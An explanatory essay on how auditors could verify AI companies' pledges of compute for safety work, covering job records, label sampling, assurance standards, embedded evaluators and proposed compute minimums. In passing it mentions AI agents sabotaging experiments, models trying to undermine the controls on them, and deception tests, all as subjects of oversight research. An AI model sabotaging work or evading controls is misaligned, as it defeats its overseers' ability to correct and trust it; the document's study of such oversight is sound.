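Most figures on such a form would come from records of individual jobs, the pieces of work that researchers, engineers and AI agents submit to a cluster. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, stores many of these records automatically.

### One job on a cluster

Suppose a safety researcher at a company wants to train a monitor to detect AI agents sabotaging experiments. She requests 64 chips for 48 hours, enters the project label "oversight research", and accepts low priority because the work isn't urgent. After 30 hours, customer traffic rises and the scheduler reassigns her chips. She last saved the job at hour 25, so it has to repeat five hours of work when it resumes, and it runs for 53 hours in all. The chips are busy for about 60 percent of that time. Four months later, the product team builds the monitor into a coding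 agent the company sells.

| Record | This job | Question it helps answer | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 64 chips for 48 hours: 3,072 GPU-hours | What did the team want? | Teams may ask for more than they need |
| Project label | "Oversight research" | Which purpose did the company assign? | Somebody may enter the wrong label |
| Priority | Low | Whose work gives way in a shortage? | A promised allotment may shrink when customers need it |
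| Chips reserved | 64 for 53 hours: 3,392 GPU-hours | What did the company set aside? | Reserved chips may sit idle |
| Chips used | Busy 60 percent of the time: 2,035 GPU-hours | How much did the chips do? | Busy chips may be repeating lost work |
| Outputs | A trained monitor and test results | What came of the job? | A product may use the results later |

The company could report 2,035, 3,072 or 3,392 GPU-hours for this job. If it reported the largest figure, interrupting its safety research would raise its safety total, because that figure includes 320 GPU-hours of repeated work.

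Only the label directly records purpose, and it is the least reliable entry. People reuse old scripts without changing the label, or assign a job to whichever project has capacity left. Once a company has made a pledge, they also have a reason to choose "safety" when in doubt. The scheduler stores whatever label it receives, so an otherwise accurate log can contain a false label. A company could prevent some honest mistakes by rejecting jobs that have no current project code and tying each code to a written plan.

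Low-priority capacity can make an allotment look larger than it is. Suppose the company announces that its safety team has access to 5,000 chips, but customers need all of them except between midnight and 6 a.m. The team gets a quarter of the hours, the equivalent of 1,250 chips, and a long training run becomes slow and awkward. Those hours are real safety compute, but they are weak evidence that the company gave anything up, because the chips might otherwise have been idle. The scheduler's log would show how often safety jobs lost their chips, and the company could publish that number.

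The researcher's monitor began as a copy of the company's main model, which took 5 million GPU-hours to train. None of those hours appear in her job's record. If the company counted 1 percent of them as safety compute, it would add 50,000 GPU-hours to its safety total, almost 15 times as many as the monitor job used. An auditor would need to know whether the total includes any base-model training, and under what rule. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum treats a chat model and a separately trained safety filter as two models, each with its own compute. An auditor can then identify the compute used to train a filter, but refusal training changes the chat model itself and has no separate total.

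The label on the monitor job may have been correct when the researcher entered it but incomplete four months later. Rewriting old records each time a product uses a safety result would keep changing past totals, so the company could keep the original label and report the reuse separately. But if the product team had scheduled the monitor for release before the job ran, the label should have named both purposes from the start.

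### Sorting the jobs automatically

A large company runs far too many computing jobs for anyone to review them all. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests using workload classifiers, programs that tag each job with an activity. The suggestion is part of its twelfth proposed metric, which covers how companies distribute compute across seven activities, from pre-training to external deployment. One classifier would tag the jobs that people submit to a cluster, and another would tag the logs of internal chats and AI agents.

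The company would need the second classifier because many people can share one running model. The scheduler may record that model as a single service that runs for months, while safety researchers and product engineers both send it requests. The company has to sort those requests to divide the model's compute between the two groups.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates this metric's feasibility as moderate to high. The metric is mainly meant to detect whether AI is taking over AI research, which might show up as a shift of compute towards internal inference. None of the seven categories separates safety from capability. To compare progress in the two, the paper relies on other measures, such as staff surveys and task-based tests. A company could add a second label for purpose, so that a job could be labelled both "evaluation" and "safety".

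Even an accurate classifier can produce a badly wrong safety share. Suppose 60 of a company's 1,000 units of compute are safety work, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time. It correctly tags 57 of the 60 units, but it also tags 47 of the other 940 as safety, so the company reports 104 units, or 10.4 percent instead of 6. Random mistakes inflate the safety total because there is so much more other work to misclassify, and this is equally true when people choose the labels. If the company has measured the error rate by hand, it can correct the total:

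(104 − 50) / 0.9 = 60

Here 50 is 5 percent of all 1,000 units. The classifier tags 95 percent of safety work and 5 percent of other work as safety, and 0.9 is the difference between those two rates.

The metric has other limits. A more efficient method could reduce the compute that a safety project needs without reducing the work done, and investors' demands could change how much compute goes to customers. The paper also recommends that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry totals, which wouldn't show whether a particular company had kept its pledge. It acknowledges that outsiders may struggle to verify figures that companies collect themselves. For example, a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company with a safety pledge would instead be tempted to overstate its safety figures. As one remedy, the paper suggests that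 companies hire outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol.

### What cloud providers and chips can show

A cloud provider charges for its chips, so it has a commercial reason to count them accurately. Its invoices are good evidence of how much capacity a company rented, whether or not the company used it. But a company with several providers, like Anthropic, needs to show an auditor the invoices from all of them, and there are no invoices for chips it owns. Some providers also invest in their customers, which makes them less independent.

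Providers can often tell training from inference without reading a customer's data. In a large training run, many chips exchange data at regular intervals for days or weeks, while chips running inference for users handle separate requests, and their load varies with the time of day. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and then learns from their scores, so one job includes both inference and training.

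Evidence from the chips could be harder to fake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes research on hardware that could confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the developer's secrets. For the most demanding audits, it proposes destructive tests on a sample of chips to look for tampering, and hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about itself and the software it is running.

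Even an auditor who knew exactly which program and data every chip had processed couldn't always tell safety work from commercial work. Suppose the auditor finds a training run that taught a model to discover security holes in software. A safety team might have run it to learn what an attacker could do, or a product team might have run the same program on the same data to sell the model to security companies. The two cases differ in what people intended and what they did with the model afterwards, which can't be determined from measurements of a chip.

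Cloud and chip evidence is better at disproving a claim than at proving one. If a company says it spent 100,000 GPU-hours training a safety model, but no provider or data centre has a trace of a training job that large, the claim is false regardless of what is in the project plan.

### Matching the totals

An audit of the share of compute used for safety could start with total GPU-hours. A hypothetical company with 10,000 chips could supply 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year. Its job records account for 78 million, and its logs of maintenance and idle time account for 7 million, which leaves 2.6 million unexplained. The company claims 4.7 million GPU-hours of safety work, about 6 percent of the hours it used.

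If the unexplained hours were ordinary work that nobody logged, safety's share would change little, to 5.8 percent. But there are more than half as many unexplained hours as hours claimed for safety, so the auditor should find out what they were used for. Comparing the job records with cloud invoices, and with electricity use for the company's own data centres, would narrow the possibilities.

Comparing the totals can also expose double counting. Suppose each team reports its own compute and the reports add up to 83 million GPU-hours, but the job records contain only 78 million. Teams must have counted some hours twice or claimed hours that nobody ran. An auditor who looked only at the number of chips would miss this, because 83 million is within the company's capacity of 87.6 million.

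The auditor has to set the permitted error as a percentage of the safety total, not of the company's total compute. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change a training compute figure by less than 5 percent, which is reasonable for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. For this company, 5 percent of all compute would be 3.9 million GPU-hours, more than four fifths of the safety claim. The Forum also excludes operations that a training run repeats to save memory, while the scheduler's log includes the time spent on them. A company that reports operations by the Forum's rules and hours from its scheduler may therefore have two totals that disagree even though it reported both honestly.

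### Testing labels on a sample

To test the labels, the auditor could pick 300 of the 4.7 million claimed GPU-hours at random and look up the job that used each one. Every hour has the same chance of selection, so a job that used 10,000 GPU-hours is about a thousand times as likely to be checked as a job that used ten. This suits a pledge stated in GPU-hours, because one mislabeled large job distorts the total more than a hundred mislabeled small ones.

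Suppose the auditor finds no wrong labels. If p is the true mislabelled share, the chance of drawing 300 correctly labelled hours is:

(1 − p)^300

If 1 percent of the claimed hours were mislabelled, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, and less if more were mislabelled. After a clean sample, the auditor can therefore give about 1 percent, or 47,000 GPU-hours, as a 95 percent upper bound on the mislabelled hours. Dividing 3 by the size of a clean sample gives a good approximation of this bound.

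| Hours sampled | Wrong labels found | Share of sample | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

The strength of an audit depends on which hours the auditor samples. If the 300 hours came from all 78 million that the company used, only about 18 would belong to safety jobs. Even if the auditor found no errors, up to 780,000 hours could be mislabelled, a sixth of the safety claim. Sampling only from the hours claimed as safety work avoids this problem, but it can't find safety work labelled as product work. That error matters less for a pledge because it understates the safety total.

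The auditor can use the same sample to estimate the overlap by checking whether the company's commercial total also includes each sampled hour. If 100 of the 300 hours appear in both totals, the overlap is about a third of the safety claim, with a 95 percent range of roughly 28 to 39 percent.

These bounds assume that the auditor can recognise every wrong label in the sample. If the auditor would notice only half of them, the bound for a clean sample of 300 doubles to 2 percent, and if only one in five, it rises to 5 percent. A company that wrote a convincing safety rationale for every product job could make detection so unlikely that a clean sample would provide almost no evidence that the labels were right. An auditor's skill can be tested by mixing in jobs whose purpose is already known, some with false labels, and counting how many of the false labels the auditor catches. Some disagreements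 would remain even with a skilled auditor, because the tests of what counts as safety can classify the same job differently.

Auditors may want to use AI to examine every job instead of a sample. Researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Auditors could check a few hundred jobs by hand and compare the results with the AI's classifications to see how far to trust the rest.

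### Asking staff and following the results

Interviews can uncover things that logs don't record. A researcher who expects a refusal may not request chips, so the scheduler has no record of the experiment she gave up. Almost everything the public knows about the compute that OpenAI's Superalignment team received came from people who had worked on or near the team. An auditor could ask staff what a sampled job was for, how often they lost chips to other teams, and whether anyone had asked them to change a label. These interviews need to take place without managers present. Even then, they are weak evidence about company totals, since most employees know only their own team's share.

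The auditor can also follow a job's outputs into products. In the monitor example, this would lead from the safety project to the coding agent. As a second check, the auditor can work backwards from a product, which can reveal safety-labelled jobs whose results the product team used without telling anyone. Both checks depend on records of which earlier models and data went into each new model.

Checking what jobs produced also guards against a cruder way to meet a pledge: running pointless jobs on the chips set aside for safety. Such jobs would pass a check of hours used, and their labels might match a real project plan. Research often fails, so a single experiment that produced nothing isn't suspicious. But if most of a project's jobs left no results, notes or code that anyone had looked at, the auditor should ask why the company ran them.

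### How much assurance?

Assurance is an independent checker's stated degree of confidence in a reported figure. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on information other than historical financial statements, has two levels. For reasonable assurance, the checker gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low. For limited assurance, the checker does less work, accepts more risk and reports whether anything suspicious came up. A separate standard, ISRS 4400, covers agreed-upon procedures, in which the checker carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without an overall conclusion.

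| Engagement | What a report on a 6 percent safety share might say |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the company calculated the share, in all material respects, according to its published definitions |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the share is materially misstated |
| Agreed-upon procedures | We looked up 300 GPU-hours; 297 had a project plan that matched the label and three had no plan |

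Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must measure the figure against criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that readers can see. A company that wanted assurance on its safety share would therefore have to publish a definition of safety work first. A practitioner might decide that a definition counting all preference training as safety wasn't neutral and refuse it, but accountants have little experience of judging such questions. A favourable report also wouldn't establish whether another definition would be better.

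Agreed-upon procedures would be a realistic start, because they don't require the practitioner to give an opinion on the whole figure. The company and the people relying on its pledge could agree to compare job totals with invoices, examine 300 GPU-hours and check whether the commercial total included them. But the company or the press might call the result an audit, and readers would then wrongly assume that the practitioner had given an opinion on the whole figure.

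ISSA 5000, a newer standard for assurance on sustainability reports, also provides for limited and reasonable assurance. It takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so it would first apply to calendar-year reports for 2027. It could cover a safety share that a company included in its sustainability report, but it doesn't require companies to report one.

### Frontier AI auditing

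Brundage and colleagues propose an audit designed for AI companies, in which outside experts with access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access to information about compute | What an auditor might establish about a safety share | Estimated cost |
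|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Mostly the company's written statements | Little beyond what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Compute allocation records and samples of training and testing logs | Whether the sampled records fit the claim | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Whether the total is right and includes all major training runs | Several million dollars a year |
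| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The same, even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

The third column applies the levels to a safety pledge, which isn't their main purpose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and how a company allocates it, mainly to catch hidden models and training runs. In their example of an AAL-3 conclusion, the auditor confirms that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. A company could disclose every run, pass that test, and still label half of its product experiments as safety. Many safety experiments would also be smaller than the threshold.

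"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. Auditors get access to allocation records starting at AAL-2, but a footnote says that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust, because checking them is technically hard. An AAL-2 report that gave the share of compute used for safety might therefore rely on allocation records that nobody had checked.

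Testing a claim that a company has made is much easier than tracking every chip well enough to rule out a secret training run. With AAL-2 access, an auditor could check a claimed safety share by matching totals and sampling labels, as long as the company wasn't falsifying its logs. Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle for a large developer. A $1 million audit would be less than 0.3 percent of the roughly $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026.

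Two other features of the proposal would suit a safety pledge. The auditor would treat a company's refusal to give access without a good reason as evidence against the company, which could help the auditor obtain budgets from before the pledge. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would also have to pay the auditor. The proposal's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, research organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for such work. That is a reason to examine the proposal critically, but it also means that some of its authors know what access companies grant in practice.

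### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised employee-like access to the independent evaluators it plans to have inside the company, who would monitor figures such as its compute allocation. Altman made the same promise of access for OpenAI that month.

METR has received the widest access at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

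METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. An evaluator could check the share of compute used for safety without customer data, because the total compute used to serve customers would be enough. Without a model's design, METR couldn't calculate training operations from a formula and would have to rely on chip-hours. CNA's list of exclusions doesn't mention job records or budgets, so METR may be able to see them, but CNA doesn't report that METR will check how Anthropic divides its compute. METR's November report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research had to deal with the growth of the company's research compute, which suggests that METR's work can include questions about compute.

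Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will evaluate models, conduct adversarial testing and examine whether models behave as intended.

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement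 learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these four projects is about how OpenAI uses its resources. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will see some of what its researchers see, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. The quoted passage doesn't mention job records or budgets. thezvi observes that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The promise of 20 percent of its 2023 compute is one of those commitments.

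Even if OpenAI added compute to the assessment's scope, its interview rules would make the work harder. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

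Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement that thezvi quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. For example, if an employee told Apollo that a safety team had received a tenth of its promised chips and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need records to back up the claim. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and OpenAI could readily cite one of these for compute records because they are commercially sensitive. The journalists who reported on the Superalignment team didn't need OpenAI's confirmation to publish what their sources told them.

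OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which could provide indirect evidence. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. If the results never changed a decision, OpenAI would have a weaker case for counting those tests as safety work.

Payment and business ties can also compromise a check on spending. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

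Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If Anthropic paid Accenture $50 million for evaluations, both companies could count the same work towards their investments, just as the giver and receiver of cloud credits could both count the credits. If Faculty later checked Anthropic's safety spending, the total would include Faculty's own fees.

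## Which rules could keep safety resources separate?

Auditors can check a safety figure only against a rule, and most pledges so far have not included one. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several rules, ranging from a share of the research budget to a legal minimum of compute. A company could formally satisfy any of them while doing little extra safety work.

### A third of the research budget

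*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) proposes one of the largest targets. According to Gan's summary, it calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Companies already keep budgets, which cover staff as well as chips. But budgets only show planned spending, and a company could count that money as already spent, as the EU did in its climate totals.

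The larger difficulty is how much a company could fit under "safety and ethical use". An invented company might divide its research and development budget like this:

| Work that could qualify | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities | 6% |
| Training on human preferences and refusals | 10% |
| Monitoring and misuse filters | 7% |
| Security | 5% |
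| Privacy, fairness and legal compliance | 6% |
| Total | 34% |

The company has met the target, though it would have needed most of the work in the last four rows anyway to sell its products. It could have done all of this before anyone proposed the target. A checker would have little to object to, because every row could reasonably count as either safety or ethical use.

The one-third target is a call to a whole industry rather than a draft regulation, and it gives a sense of how much Bengio and colleagues think is missing. Its broad category also covers work that helps people whom biased or intrusive systems harm today. To turn the target into a rule, a regulator could divide it, for example by requiring that 10 of the 33 percentage points go to research with no product use. The company in the table would then fall at least 4 points short.

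### Minimum shares of compute

In August 2026, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that the US government require frontier companies to use a minimum of about 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers and a minimum of about 25 percent for safety research that they publish. At most 5 percent would remain for making models more capable. The proposal is meant to slow the research that the group considers most dangerous while letting companies earn money from their existing models.

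The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum. The group calls its proposals tentative and recommends testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent before anyone relies on one.

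Some companies would have to change little to meet the opening figure of 5 percent. Anthropic's safety research probably already uses about 4 percent of its total compute. Based on the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026, 5 percent would be about $450 million and 25 percent about $2.2 billion. The first stage would therefore test whether the rule can be enforced, and most of the extra safety work would come later, if at all.

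Having two minimums makes double counting more harmful. AI Futures Project counts compute that improves the monitoring of running models among the uses for safety. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and spends 10 of them monitoring its customers' AI agents. If those 10 count towards both minimums, the compute left for capability research is:

100 − (70 + 25 − 10) = 15

The company has met both minimums but has three times as much compute for capability research as the rule was meant to allow. A regulator could prevent this by letting each unit of compute count towards only one minimum. The company would then have to choose whether to count monitoring as serving customers or as safety.

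A company could get around the customer minimum, even though bills and outside users make it seem easy to check. It could have a partner use its models to generate training data, count that as customer use, and buy back the best results. It could also train new models on records of customer use. AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. Auditors with employee-level access would check the claimed use, though the group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh.

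The group's simplest option is a temporary pause on research, with all compute going to outside customers. An auditor would then have no research to classify. But safety research would stop too, and if some of it were allowed to continue, the auditor would again have to distinguish it from capability research.

### Does publication remove the motive to cheat?

AI Futures Project expects that a regulator would find this distinction very hard to draw, because companies know more about their research than the regulator does and most of it will probably mix the two. It proposes requiring companies to publish, by default, the results of every job on the reserved compute, along with all the code except what is approved in advance for withholding, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the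 full records and make sure that any progress on capability was published.

The group reasons that a company would gain little from sneaking capability research into this compute, since it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. This is a good argument when the company is free to spend the compute elsewhere, but under a legal minimum it must spend it on published work, whatever research it chooses.

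A capability finding might be worth $10 million to a company if kept secret and $2 million if published, since rivals could then use it but the company would still have a head start. An alignment experiment on the same chips would earn the company nothing. The chips cost the same either way, so the company does better by running the capability experiment. The temptation to do so would be greatest under the full minimums, when only 5 percent of compute is left for private capability research. It would disappear if publishing helped rivals more than the company, as it might for a company with a large lead.

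Some dual-purpose work also gives rivals very little to copy. If a company trains its own chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and to stop inventing facts, it can publish the code and the test scores while its customers use the improved chatbot. Unless the company must also publish the trained model, most of the commercial benefit stays private, so requiring publication is least effective for the work that companies are most likely to count twice.

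It also lets outsiders see what the company did. An obvious product experiment in a folder of safety research would embarrass the company. But this works only if somebody reads the folder, as the EU's auditors read Slovakia's tourism plans.

AI Futures Project worries that companies may keep their newest code out of published experiments so that it doesn't leak. Allowing more redactions would reduce this problem but make it easier to hide capability work. In disputed cases, auditors ruling on redactions would also still have to judge whether a passage contains progress on capability, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

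There is also safety research that a company shouldn't publish. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could itself help someone build one. A rule that gave no credit for such work would discourage companies from doing it.

### Auditors and donations

AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive with publication. Companies would keep their safety research private, and outside auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate what each company would gain by building any capability findings into its best models. The government would adjust the minimum based on the size of those gains.

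A pledge could set its target for safety research after subtracting the research's help to capability. If the target is 20 units and a fifth of safety research spills over into capability, the company must use 25 units, because 25 − 5 = 20. If two fifths spills over, it must use about 33.3. This would give the company a reason to choose research with less commercial value, which a pledge is supposed to encourage.

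The weak point of a rule that keeps findings private is that an auditor would have to estimate how much a finding would improve a model that nobody has built yet. The company would know more than the auditor and would want a low estimate. Publishing the findings avoids this estimate but reveals methods. Keeping them private allows the rule to cover the newest models, but makes it depend much more on the auditor's skill and independence.

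A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits. This separates safety from commercial use better than the other options if the nonprofits choose their own projects, because they can confirm what they received and have no product to improve. But a company could donate its oldest chips, or hours in the middle of the night. It could also donate access to its own models instead of raw compute, and count the same hours as both use by outside customers and safety research. Existing nonprofits might also struggle to use very large donations well. A quarter of Anthropic's bill would have been more than $2 billion in six months.

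AI Futures Project suggests a sharper boundary for a separate rule that would let only older AI models assist with research. Companies could do AI safety research only on the published share of their compute. This would stop a company from escaping the restriction by renaming a private project as safety research, but it would also prevent useful safety work in private.

### Who gives up the compute?

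A minimum share for safety leaves less for other uses. In Gan's model, the shares for capability research, safety research and customers add up to one, so the uses cannot overlap. Gan also assumes that a regulator can observe the three uses and enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own. His results therefore describe what a good rule would require if the counting problem were already solved.

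The regulator in the model tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. It is not allowed to reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any capability advance by more than 12 months. If the compute for safety comes from serving customers, they get less service but capability advances on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays each advance, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. However, the world also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

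The best source of compute for extra safety work depends largely on what happens when capability research is finished. If customers could immediately use all the compute that capability research no longer needs, delaying the research would hurt them a lot, and in Gan's main case the extra safety compute should come from customers' share. If they couldn't use it, delay would do little harm, and capability research should give up some compute too. The answer also depends on how much compute capability research uses at the start and how strongly it depends on compute.

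In the scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent if nothing changes. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking resources from customers lowers that chance to about 58 percent. If customers give up the same total amount but more of it early, the chance falls to about 51 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, giving up more early lowers the risk to about 14 percent. Like Gan's other risk figures, these depend on an assumed scenario.

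AI Futures Project would begin with a low share and raise it, because nobody yet knows whether the rule would work. Gan sees an advantage in spending early, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Both can be right, which is a reason to start the trial soon.

Gan's formula also shows why it matters whether safety work advances capability. In his scenario, capability research that keeps its usual half of the compute finishes in month 18. With a smaller constant share x, it finishes in month:

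12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √(x / 0.5))

Under AI Futures Project's full minimums, x is 5 percent and research finishes in about month 33, a delay of 15 months. That breaks Gan's 12-month limit. But AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capability as much as another 5 percent of compute. At 10 percent, research finishes in about month 28, and the 10-month delay is within the limit. (This is a rough combination of two sets of assumptions, and neither set is well tested.)

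When safety research also advances capability, a safety rule causes less delay and lost service. In Gan's model, a regulator who knew about this spillover would require more safety research. A regulator who didn't know would have to set a rule whose delay and lost service would be acceptable either way, and might require too little. This is why Gan finds it so valuable to know whether the spillover exists.

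### Disclosure without a minimum

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a lighter approach in which frontier companies would publish how they divide their compute among tasks such as pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, research outside training, and commercial inference. It thinks the commercial risks of publishing these figures are manageable and that the public interest in them outweighs those risks.

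That list has no entry for safety, so a company could publish every figure on it and readers would still not know how much of the post-training taught a model to refuse dangerous requests and how much made it better at sales. Once a company had sorted its compute, adding the exclusive and inclusive safety shares would take little more work.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same proposals by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends against legally requiring companies to publish this information. The paper would reserve mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how models should behave. This keeps the burden of regulation low, but the companies with the worst figures would have the most reason not to publish them.

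Two other recommendations from the Institute for Progress could do more for safety pledges. One is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines on the appropriate division of resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would need to define both categories, and companies could use those definitions in their pledges.

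The institute also suggests that CAISI sign contracts with frontier companies that include compute subsidies for their alignment teams. Someone other than the company would then be paying for safety compute, which isn't the case with voluntary pledges. But a company might quietly give the team less of its own compute in response, much as local governments cut their own school funding when they receive outside aid.

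The rules differ in what they leave to a checker:

| Rule | What a checker must judge | How a company could meet it and miss the aim |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the budget for safety and ethical use | Whether each item fits a very broad category | Relabel security, privacy and product safety |
| 70 percent of compute for outside customers | Whether the demand is genuine | Have a partner generate training data and buy it back |
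| A minimum of published safety research | Whether the publication is complete and the redactions are fair | Use old code, or publish work that helps only its own model |
| A minimum of audited safety research | Purpose and likely commercial return | Persuade the auditor that the return is small |
| Donated compute | Whether an independent group received and used it | Give old chips, unwanted hours or access to its own products |
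| Voluntary figures by task | Whether the totals match the records | Choose categories that hide the overlap |

Donated compute separates safety from commercial use better than any other rule in the table, but it can't replace research inside the company on models that outsiders may not see. A workable rule would probably combine a modest donated share with an audited internal one and count each unit of compute once.

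### Could the US government impose a minimum?

AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. A commenter on its post disagrees, arguing that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, so the government would have to stretch one of two older laws. The commenter considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act a poor candidate because the Supreme Court refused to let a president use it for peacetime tariffs. The commenter sees the Defense Production Act as a poor fit too, because it is meant to increase factory output and a compute minimum for safety would restrict some of what data centres do.

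Writing a rule under an existing law routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and companies could then sue. One reader estimates that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replies that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. No court has ruled on either reader's legal argument. The first reader's objection is strong against the claim that little preparation is necessary, but weaker against the minimums themselves, which Congress could enact. AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress to act and suggests that state governments or agreements between companies might be able to enforce others.

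Agreements between companies would avoid the delay but would depend on the companies' consent. As another commenter points out, METR's access at Anthropic is voluntary, and a company could narrow such access as soon as an audit threatened to constrain it. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry, and auditors checking a compute minimum would need the same right.

### What do current laws require?

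California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the closest thing to a test case. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, outside assessment, protection against theft and internal governance. The law doesn't require companies to disclose how much money, staff or compute they devote to any of these subjects, whether in the framework, in the reports that accompany new models, or in the regular summaries of internal risks that they send to the state.

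Still, a company could use SB 53 to make a pledge binding. The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise to give safety a certain share of compute would probably become enforceable if the company wrote it into the framework. The company could later remove the promise but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets from the published version if it explained the redaction and kept the unredacted text for five years. No company has to include such a promise, and the legal risk gives companies a reason not to.

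The Institute for Progress finds that New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks, but that federal and state laws require companies to disclose very little publicly about how they use their compute. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes somewhat closer to keeping safety resources separate. Under the code, the management of companies that sign it should ensure that the people responsible for managing serious risks have appropriate resources, including money and compute. The code sets no minimum share, and companies don't have to publish the amounts.

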